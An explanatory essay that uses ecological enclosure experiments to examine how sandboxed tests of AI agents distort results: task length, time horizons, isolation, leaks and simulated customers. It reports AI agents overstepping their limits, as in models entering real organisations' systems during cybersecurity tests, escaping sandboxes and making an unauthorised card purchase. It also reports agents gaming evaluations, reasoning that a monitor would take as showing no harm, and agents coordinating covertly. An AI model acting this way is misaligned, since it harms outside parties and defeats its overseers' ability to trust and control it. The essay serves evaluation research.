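The timing of predation affected zooplankton numbers even when the average number of predators was the same. In one set of tanks, four anchovies per cubic metre stayed throughout the experiment. In another, the researchers repeatedly added 14 per cubic metre for a short time and then removed them, mimicking a passing school. Both sets received about 3,000 fish-hours per cubic metre, but zooplankton were significantly scarcer in the tanks where the fish stayed.

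An experimenter can sometimes compensate for a model's small size by distorting another of its properties. For example, groundwater flows through a marsh at a rate proportional to *k*Δ*H*/*L*, where *k* is the permeability of the sediment, Δ*H* the drop in height and *L* the length. The time it spends in the marsh is therefore proportional to *L*²/(*k*Δ*H*). Water would pass through a 6-metre tank 10,000 times faster than through a 600-metre marsh with the same drop, unless the tank's sediment were 10,000 times less permeable. Petersen and colleagues propose adjustments of this kind but warn that they may disrupt the sediment's chemistry.

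### Steps, hours, files and simultaneous tasks

Stewart and colleagues describe experiments by their extent in time, space and biological complexity, which they note can vary independently. For an AI agent, the number of steps and the elapsed time are separate variables, because agents work at a different speed from people. The size of the file system is the closest equivalent to spatial extent, and simultaneous tasks add complexity.

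According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A sandboxed agent might therefore finish a week of human work in a day. The run would then miss changes that might occur over a week, such as colleagues editing the files or a password expiring. The length of a run is best measured relative to the process being studied. A one-day run covers 24 cycles of an hourly backup but only about a thirtieth of a monthly billing cycle. A tester could compensate by moving the sandbox's clock forward between steps and applying a week's worth of edits, if there is a record of what such edits look like.

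A larger file system can make a task harder without requiring new kinds of steps. Suppose an agent must find the note listing a company's protected files. If it opens files one at a time, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of files. If it searches for a keyword, the number of searches stays the same but the number of false matches increases. With one chance match per thousand files, a test server of 3,000 files gives 3 false matches, and a company server of 3 million gives 3,000. A tester could check these predictions by running the same task on servers of three sizes.

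Simultaneous tasks can interfere with one another. With *k* tasks, *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs might interfere, which is one pair for two tasks and 45 for ten. The anchovy experiment is also a reason not to spread requests evenly through a test, even if the daily average is right. Ten requests at nine o'clock may affect an agent differently from ten spaced over a day.

METR's measure of task length deliberately leaves out both of these variables. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up. A search through ten million words is treated the same way. A long time horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can cope with a huge file server or a crowded inbox.

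### Per-step reliability and the time horizon

If an agent must get all *n* steps of a task right, and gets each one right with independent probability *p*, its chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. At 0.99 per step, the agent finishes about 90 per cent of 10-step tasks, half of 69-step tasks and 13 per cent of 200-step tasks. To finish 90 per cent of 200-step tasks, it would need about 0.9995 per step. A small chance of error at each step can therefore make long tasks fail even if no single step is difficult. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly noted that agents of the time seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

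METR's time horizon makes it possible to test the arithmetic. METR measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it, and an agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which METR predicts success half the time. The prediction comes from a logistic curve:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If failures instead occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80 per cent horizon would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50 per cent horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, lists METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.18. With a constant failure rate, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 44 minutes. The two models differ most on long tasks. At ten times the 50 per cent horizon, a logistic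 curve through GPT-5's two figures gives 13 per cent success, while a constant failure rate gives 0.1 per cent.

The choice of curve may account for some of this. METR (2026) found that its logistic model is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. A 100 per cent increase would close the gap between 25 and 44 minutes.

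Repeated runs give clearer evidence against the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. METR runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, the agent would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64, and fail all six times on about one in 64. GPT-5's failures therefore depended much more on the task than on luck.

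One explanation is that the agent cannot do some kinds of step. If one step in a hundred were of such a kind, the agent would still finish 13 per cent of 200-step tasks on average, but they would be the same tasks every time. An agent that slipped at random on one step in a hundred would have the same average. A second attempt helps only with random slips.

Agents also correct themselves. If an agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, a failure rate of 1 per cent per step becomes 0.1 per cent, and its success rate over 200 steps rises from 13 to 82 per cent. Errors that it doesn't catch can lower the success rate, since they stay in the files and later steps build on them. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. If the harness has dropped that part of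 the history, the agent may try the same failed fix again.

Newer agents seem to stay coherent for much longer than those of 2025. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review based on early access, reports that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a single run. This is a user's impression and gives no failure rate. A success rate could also miss lapses, because an agent can stop following one of its original instructions at step 250 and still finish the job at step 400. To find out whether the long history caused the lapse, a tester could copy the sandbox from just before step 250 and give it to a fresh agent with the original instructions. If, over repeated runs, the fresh agent complies and the continuing one does not, the history is responsible. If both ignore the instruction, the cause is more likely the state of the work at that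 point, and a short test starting there would reveal the problem.

### Longer and messier tasks

By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best agents. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The interval is so wide because the suite had too few long tasks, not because of a fundamental effect or an artifact of the sandbox.

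METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated suite adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year.

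The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and an error that grew with task length could also change the doubling time. This possibility deserves more attention now because most human times in the new suite are estimates.

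The same proportional increase in human time can also raise difficulty by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. It therefore increased much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Petersen and colleagues warn of similar irregularities in ecology, where a relation can flatten or change abruptly beyond the sizes tested.

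METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in complexity at least as much as in length. Most of the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and the new suite includes some that require judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are few such tasks, so they provide little evidence about the rate of improvement.

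Company data suggest a large gap between AI performance on tidy tasks and on everyday ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80 per cent horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he extrapolated from the models' benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that no model met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

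Naam's ratios combine several differences. The METR-style figures are extrapolations, and company staff choose and grade their tasks in their own ways. The units also differ, because METR times skilled people who are new to the project. Work that takes a newcomer two hours might take an insider twenty minutes, which alone would make the same agent's horizon six times longer. Still, success falls with task length in both settings, though the numbers from the enclosed test do not carry over, as in the nitrogen recycling comparison.

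| Result for agents | Kind of effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls as tasks get longer | Fundamental | It occurs in METR's suite and in company work |
| The horizon is a particular number of hours | Partly an artifact | Tidy tasks, automatic scoring and newcomers' times lengthen it |
| Success falls as tasks get messier | Probably fundamental | Ordinary work is messier than the suite, and agents do worse on it |
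| A run fails because it reaches the tester's token limit | Artifact, unless deployment has the same limit | The agent runs out of a resource, as the anchovies did |
| False matches multiply in a larger file system | Fundamental if confirmed | Real servers would produce them too |

A tester can look for some artifacts without leaving the sandbox. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens to finish. If success on long tasks rises when the tester doubles the token limit but stays level after another doubling, the limit no longer affects the result. An ecologist could use the same method to find the smallest tank in which anchovies grow normally. The method works only for quantities the tester can vary. Doubling the token limit would not reveal that a task description is tidier than any real request.

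## Boundaries: isolation, simulated tools and leaks

A sandbox's boundary is meant to keep an agent away from real systems, but it causes problems. The agent can act on the test's own software. Blocking the network removes information the agent would have in deployment, and a gap in the block can connect the agent to real systems.

### Algae on the walls

Algae on a tank wall produce oxygen and take up nutrients, so they distort measurements of the tank as a whole. The size of the distortion should depend on how much wall there is for each cubic metre of water. A cylinder of radius *r*, filled to depth *z*, has a wall area of 2π*rz* and a volume of π*r*²*z*, so

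wall area / volume = 2π*rz* / π*r*²*z* = 2/*r*

The depth cancels out. The narrowest of the Maryland tanks, with a radius of 0.18 metres, had about 11 square metres of wall per cubic metre of water. The widest, with a radius of 1.8 metres, had about 1.1. Petersen and colleagues therefore predicted that the walls' share of total productivity would be inversely proportional to the radius:

P_wall / P_total = C₃/*r*

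They tested this by measuring the wall algae and the open water separately in small chambers. The walls' share fell as the tanks got wider, but not along the predicted curve. Productivity per square metre of wall also changed with the radius, possibly because wall algae in wider tanks got more light or nutrients. If so, an experimenter who measured wall growth in a narrow tank and scaled it by 2/*r* would underestimate it in a wide one. Cleaning the walls removes the problem, but only a small percentage of the mesocosm studies in the team's literature review had involved it.

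An enclosure's walls can also stir the water inside it. In one case Schindler cites, waves shook the walls and made the water mix vertically faster than in the surrounding lake.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

The closest equivalent in a sandbox is behaviour aimed at the test apparatus. In the file-server task, an agent that found the program that checks for the protected files could replace those files with empty ones of the same names. It would pass the test, but a real company would have lost its records.

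METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16 per cent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. If an agent appears to pass half of such tasks but cheats in 16 per cent of those passes, its success rate without cheating is 42 per cent. The true rate could be lower, since reviewers can count only the cheating they notice. The 16 per cent figure comes from long tasks and models from early 2026, so it may not hold for short tasks or newer models.

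A larger sandbox offers little protection against an agent finding the scoring script, because the agent can search for it. A rule like 2/*r* would suggest otherwise, since the script's share of the files the agent can open falls from a tenth when there are 10 to a ten-thousandth when there are 10,000. It is more useful to measure the unwanted part separately, as the ecologists did. For agents, this means reading the trajectories and reporting the success rate with and without exploits.

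A tester can also move the scoring program outside the container, although the agent may still guess what it checks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic looked for training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. A classifier flagged 2 to 3 per cent of episodes for Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, or roughly 1 per cent of all episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check. It did not need access to the scoring program to make that argument.

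When an agent exploits a scoring script, the sandbox is only partly the cause. Deployment has no scoring script, but it has software tests, sales targets and approval steps that an agent could satisfy in the wrong way. An exploit that depends on a file left in the container by mistake mostly reflects how the container was set up, whereas a willingness to cross a clear limit reflects the agent. That willingness varies greatly between models. Anthropic gave eight models tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

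### What the wall keeps out

Ecologists express exchange as the share of an enclosure's water replaced each day. Its inverse is the residence time, the time it takes to replace the full volume. This is ten days at a rate of 10 per cent a day and two hours at 1,200 per cent. According to Petersen and colleagues, most mesocosm experiments have no exchange at all.

The team showed how much this can matter in experiments on pondweed, an underwater plant, and the algae that grow on its leaves and shade it. Some earlier studies had found that extra nutrients harmed underwater plants by feeding these algae, while others found little effect. The studies also differed in how fast they replaced the water. The team therefore planted pondweed in 1-cubic-metre tanks and replaced 100, 300, 600 or 1,200 per cent of the water each day for six weeks, with three tanks at each rate. It ran separate experiments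 with nutrient-poor and nutrient-rich water.

At low exchange rates, the pondweed used up the nutrients in the water and the algae on its leaves grew poorly. At high rates, nutrients kept arriving however much the pondweed took up, and the algae grew well. An ecologist who tested only one rate could have reached either of the earlier conclusions, depending on the rate.

The effect of exchange also depends on how rich in nutrients the incoming water is. In another experiment, the team replaced 0, 10 or 30 per cent of the water a day in tanks of drifting algae and zooplankton. Faster exchange increased the algae whether the new water was rich or poor in nutrients, but it reduced the zooplankton when the water was rich and increased them when it was poor. With rich water, the zooplankton had plenty of food, so their numbers depended on how fast the outflow washed them away. With poor water,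 they were short of food, and the new nutrients fed the algae they ate.

A large enclosure can have the same problem. Schindler describes one in Blelham Tarn, an English lake, that held 10,000 cubic metres, a thousand times the volume of the largest Maryland tanks. Its drifting algae declined compared with those in the lake outside because the wall kept out nutrients from the surrounding land. The decline was slow enough that a short experiment could have missed it.

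### Blocked networks, mocked tools and stored websites

Like the Blelham Tarn enclosure, a sandbox with a blocked network is cut off from outside inputs. It may hold thousands of documents, but no new email arrives, nobody corrects a mistake in the instructions and no supplier changes a price. Longer runs miss more of these events. Mocked tools have the same limitation, since none of their replies come from outside the test.

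Testers often replace websites with stored copies so that every agent sees the same pages. These copies do not update, but their age matters only if the task depends on pages that change. Suppose 1 per cent of the relevant pages change each day, independently of one another. After 30 days, 74 per cent of the copies would still match the live site, and after 100 days, 37 per cent. Outdated pages would hardly affect a question about a historical event, but they could make a price-comparison test useless.

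As with the zooplankton, the direction of the error depends on what the live site would have brought in. It might have a newer, clearer help page, which would make the task easier, or outages, pop-up windows and checks that block automated visitors, which would make it harder. In one of the incidents described below, Mythos 5 spent most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions trying to meet the registration requirements of live websites. A stored copy would probably have had no working registration. If the tester had simulated registration, the agent might have registered at the first attempt.

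A tester could separate these effects by giving an agent the same harmless look-up tasks on a live site and on a copy made that day, then repeating the tasks on both a month later. The difference in scores on the first day would show the effect of lost interaction. If the difference grew over the month, the increase would come from the copy's age, provided that the tester had updated the correct answers for the live site.

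A filter is a compromise between a sealed sandbox and an open one. The Maryland tanks received estuary water that had been filtered to remove most organisms but still carried nutrients. A sandbox can similarly admit pages from an approved list of websites and block everything else. But the ecologists found that pumping water back and forth between a tank of underwater plants and a tank of plankton affected the plants and their algae more strongly than supplying filtered water alone, even at similar nutrient concentrations. An agent that can read a live forum but not post there also has a one-way supply, so it never has to deal with a person's reply to something it wrote. The filter isn't strictly one-way, however, because every request for a page can carry information out.

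Training on mocked websites may affect how an agent behaves once deployed. Anthropic trains its models partly on such websites, and found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying the website was fake. In one case, it bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card, without clear permission, because it believed it was in a sandbox. It was right that the website was fake, but Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. That bias would then persist in deployment, where a model could make the same mistake with a real card.

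### The leaking curtain in Lake 226

The plastic curtain across Lake 226 was meant to keep phosphorus out of the southwest half, which received only nitrogen and carbon. Lewis and Wurtsbaugh, two critics of phosphorus control, later used early data from the site to argue that nitrogen alone had increased the algae there. Schindler replied that the curtain had leaked phosphorus several times and that a forest fire in the surrounding land had supplied more. Researchers at another lake had used nitrogen isotopes to trace nutrients leaking around a similar curtain. Schindler concluded that curtains do not isolate parts of a lake well enough for comparisons over several years.

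The leak weakens one conclusion about Lake 226 much more than another. Suppose phosphorus increases the algae by Δ, and the leak produces a fraction *f* of that increase in the untreated half. The measured difference between the halves is then

(1 − *f*)Δ

With a leak of 20 per cent, a true difference of 10 units would appear as 8. Because the leak makes phosphorus look less powerful than it is, the large observed difference is still good evidence for its effect. The small increase in the southwest half is poor evidence for an effect of nitrogen, because leaked phosphorus could explain it. To rule out an effect of nitrogen, though, the researchers would need to know how much phosphorus had crossed the curtain and how the algae had responded to it.

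### Models that reached real systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests all came from one evaluation company, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains this type of test, called capture the flag, in which the agent has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

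In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but it did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

The other two companies described similar errors. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta incident to a configuration error, and the software developer Willison (2026) quotes a company statement attributing it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. There too, the model was not supposed to have internet access, and the fictional company had the same name as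 a real one. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

Anthropic initially found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and in August it found a fourth that its search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models differed in what they wrote about the systems they had reached.

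| Model | Its stated view of the systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (the run studied most closely) | Real, but part of the exercise | The real system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A copy of the internet, and later real | It stopped after deciding that the target was real |

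In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had acted on false information. It withdrew that view in September after closer study. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

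The evidence for the new view comes largely from replaying the runs. Researchers took a transcript up to a chosen point, edited one piece of evidence in it and let the model continue many times. At one such point, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays without signs of a real network and about 88 per cent with them. It went ahead about as often in both cases, in roughly 45 per cent of replays. Only a message stating outright that the host was on the public internet made it abandon its original route in every replay.

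Evidence about permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than evidence that the target was real. The model acted against the real company's system in about 69 per cent of unedited replays, and in 67 per cent when a record showed that the company was a long-established business. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a firm message from the operator reduced it to zero. These replays began in the middle of a run, so the models may partly have been continuing what they had already started.

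*Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Google, by contrast, did not regard its own model's behaviour as misalignment, and said that Gemini had stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies. Stopping is better than continuing, but a few stops are weak evidence of a reliable habit. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, but when researchers replayed that run from the turn at which it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5.5 per cent of replays. Similar replays of the Gemini runs would show whether its stops were more dependable.

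An earlier incident at OpenAI had a different cause. Reuters reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, not through a connection that somebody had left open. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark when they broke out, so exploiting the scoring and escaping the sandbox may be connected. In a simplified simulation of this incident, none of the eight production models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in settings that encouraged exploiting the scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs.

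### How a leak affects the result

A leak makes a test less safe and changes what it measures, and it can bias the score in either direction. An agent that strays onto a real company's system and spends hours there cannot find the information hidden on the fictional company's computer, so it fails despite showing considerable skill. Another agent might find the answer online and pass without the skill the test was meant to measure.

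The leaking runs were not good samples of deployment either, because an operator would not normally tell an agent with a working internet connection that it had none. Anthropic accepts that its models might have behaved differently if it had told them about the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test without this confusion, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Such behaviour can therefore occur without false information about the connection, though false information may make it more common.

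In the run with the early version of Opus 4.6, the sandbox also gave the model no working way to stop. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and it tried seven more times before the run was over. It went on to enter systems outside the test. The inability to stop was an enclosure artifact, since an agent in deployment can usually report that it is stuck, but the model's decision to attack other systems instead of waiting was not an artifact.

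Leaks can also connect runs that testers treat as separate. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, and the model found user accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other copies of the model had created. In the OpenAI case, Fortune reports that the models had used an internal message board to help one another without OpenAI's knowledge.

The number of incidents is a poor guide to how likely the behaviour is. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But a model could do this kind of harm only if it found the open connection, and it had most reason to look for one when it was failing at the intended task. The relevant rate is the share of runs under those conditions that were harmful, which could be far higher.

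Anthropic tried to measure that rate by rebuilding the situation inside a sealed simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. In every harmful run, the model had stated, this time correctly, that at least some of what it dealt with was fake. Better design can reduce this flaw but not remove it. The simulation can compare models under the same conditions, but it cannot establish how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

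A tester can look for leaks before and during a run. The researchers who used nitrogen isotopes had a tracer they could recognise on the wrong side of the curtain. A sandbox tester can similarly send a harmless request from inside the container to an outside server that the tester owns. If the request arrives, the boundary is open. The tester needs to repeat the check from every machine the agent can reach and after every change of settings.

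An agent's claim that its environment is simulated is a poor substitute for checking. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could. The reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to rule out harm.

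## Simulated users, other agents and adversaries

A deployed agent deals with customers, colleagues, other agents and sometimes attackers, much as an organism in a lake lives among predators, grazers and competitors. An experimenter has to leave these parties out or provide substitutes, and either choice can change the result.

### Missing predators and uniform surroundings

Schindler found that small enclosures lacked large predators, among other animals, partly because large predators are sparse. If a lake has one predatory fish per 100 cubic metres, about 99 per cent of 1-cubic-metre enclosures placed at random would contain none, and almost all the others would contain one, at a hundred times the natural density. Predation in an enclosure of that size is therefore either too low or too high. Small enclosures also lack night-active animals. Some of these spend the day near the bottom and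 swim up to feed after dark, so surface water collected at noon does not contain them.

Leaving out a predator can reverse a comparison between species. A water flea species that grows fast but is easy for fish to see would outcompete a slower-growing, less visible species in a tank without fish, but the slower-growing one might outcompete it in a lake with fish.

If all the customers in an agent test behave alike, the agent that suits that kind of customer may look best for everyone. Duffy (2008), in *Why biodiversity is important to the functioning of real-world ecosystems*, describes a similar problem in ecology, arguing that single species appear to dominate in experiments largely because the conditions are simple. Suppose species A produces 10 units in sun and 2 in shade, while species B produces 4 in sun and 8 in shade. In a sunny tank, A alone produces 10, and adding B cannot improve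 on that. In a habitat that is half sun and half shade, either species alone averages 6, but together they can reach 9 if each grows where it does best. Duffy concludes that experiments probably underestimate the importance of biodiversity.

### A test with a simulated customer

Many tests of customer-service agents use a second language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

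In one retail task, a model plays a customer who wants to return an air purifier. It receives written instructions, hidden from the agent, that give the customer's details and goal. The agent receives the shop's policies and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. The customer asks for a return, and the two models then take turns. The agent asks for a name and postcode, looks up the account, finds the order and asks the customer to confirm. It then records the return in the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent has given the customer any information the task requires. The agent succeeds only if it passes both checks.

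The customer decides what to tell the agent and when, so changing who plays the customer can make the same task easier or harder, even though the final check stays the same.

### People in the customer's place

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people. The second is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
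|---|---|---|
| Participants | Roughly 340, from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, from the US |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2 per cent (US participants) | 63.6 per cent |
| Success with simulated customers | 50 per cent, by choice of tasks | Up to 77.8 per cent |

Seshadri and colleagues first ran every retail task five times with a simulated customer. They then chose three tasks at each level of success, from none in five to five in five, so the simulated average is 50 per cent. The overall gap is small, but the gaps at some levels of success are larger. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of US participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five.

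Chance probably explains part of the first gap. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so choosing tasks with no successes includes some on which the agent was merely unlucky. The agent would do better on those in a second round even with the same simulated customer. The fall from 60 to 39 per cent is harder to explain this way, although it is based on only three tasks. Running the 18 chosen tasks again with the simulated customer would show how much chance contributed.

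Zhou, Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by using all 165 tasks in their comparison. They tested 31 models as customers, and most of the general-purpose ones gave the agent a higher success rate than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour gave lower rates. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, and one of the four sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, is more favourable to such training. It reports that simulators trained on real users' conversations substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance, exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. Both accounts may be right, since a score can fall because the simulated customer is realistic or because it is incompetent, and the score alone does not show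 which.

Simulated customers were much more polite than people. GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49.0 per cent of its turns, while people used them in 15.3 per cent of theirs. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference, 39.2 per cent compared with 19.9 per cent. Politeness alone probably has little effect on whether the right entry ends up in a database.

The completeness of users' messages is likely to matter more. Of GPT-4o's turns, 1.0 per cent had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. In the air purifier task, GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in 3 turns. The human participant answered in fragments, was unsure which order it was, and needed 8 turns. An agent that deals only with well-organised customers rarely has to ask for missing information.

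People were also more persistent. In an airline task where the agent had the wrong reservation, the participant kept saying so. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation, even though the agent had just said it did not match the trip. Across all conversations, GPT-4o used phrases that suggest a change of plan in 19.1 per cent of turns, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. The count relies on words such as "instead", so it does not measure how often a customer gave in after an actual mistake.

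In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulated customer to behave more like a person by revealing information gradually, pushing back and varying its tone. With these instructions, its overall similarity to people fell. Its share of polite turns dropped from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human figure of 11 per cent, but its share of uncertain turns rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human figure of 6 per cent.

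Testing with a simulated customer also produces a single success rate, whereas an agent's success with real people varies between groups. In the US part of the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

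Studies with human participants can also introduce artifacts. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They traced the failure to the customer in 62.2 per cent of the conversations with people and 40.0 per cent of the simulated ones. Some of this reflects the ambiguity that real customers bring. But the participants were acting out somebody else's request from a script, which they could misread, whereas real customers know what they want. The success rate with participants may therefore be lower than it would be with real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues discarded conversations in which participants had played their parts badly, which should reduce this error.

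### Whether the ranking of agents survives

Developers who use simulated customers can reply that they only need to compare agents. Simulated customers are cheap and repeatable, and an error that raises every agent's score equally does not affect the comparison. If *r* is an agent's success rate with people, *b* the error common to all agents and *e* the error particular to that agent, the difference between two simulated scores is

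(*r*₁ + *b* + *e*₁) − (*r*₂ + *b* + *e*₂) = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

Comparing agents in the same simulation cancels only the errors that affect them equally. Suppose an agent that asks good questions succeeds with 64 per cent of people, and one that rarely asks succeeds with 60 per cent. If simulated customers volunteer everything, the first might gain 10 points and the second 16, so the worse agent would lead by 76 to 74. Similarly, the fast-growing water flea wins in a tank without fish because their absence helps it more than it helps its competitors.

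Neither of the two studies above can test the reply, because each had people talk to only one agent. The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants on maths tutoring and document writing. It gave simulated users detailed profiles of these people and used a language model to rate the assistants. The ratings correlated with people's own at 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, at less than 3 per cent of the cost.

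Two features of the design probably raise those figures. First, the researchers calculated each correlation over 27 combinations of assistant and either difficulty level or document type, so hard problems could lower both sets of ratings and produce agreement unrelated to the assistants. Second, the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulated users were meant to reproduce, and a tester has no such record for a new user.

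Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, studied work closer to that of deployed agents, such as building web apps and games. They ranked nine agents by real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions each, then ranked them again using six different simulators. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs of agents in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite orders. Nine agents form 36 pairs. If there were no ties, the best simulator's score of 0.67 means 30 pairs in the right order and 6 reversed, and another simulator's score of 0.44 means 26 and 10. The second simulator ranked the agents less accurately even though it had behaved more like real users than the first, both on average and in individual sessions.

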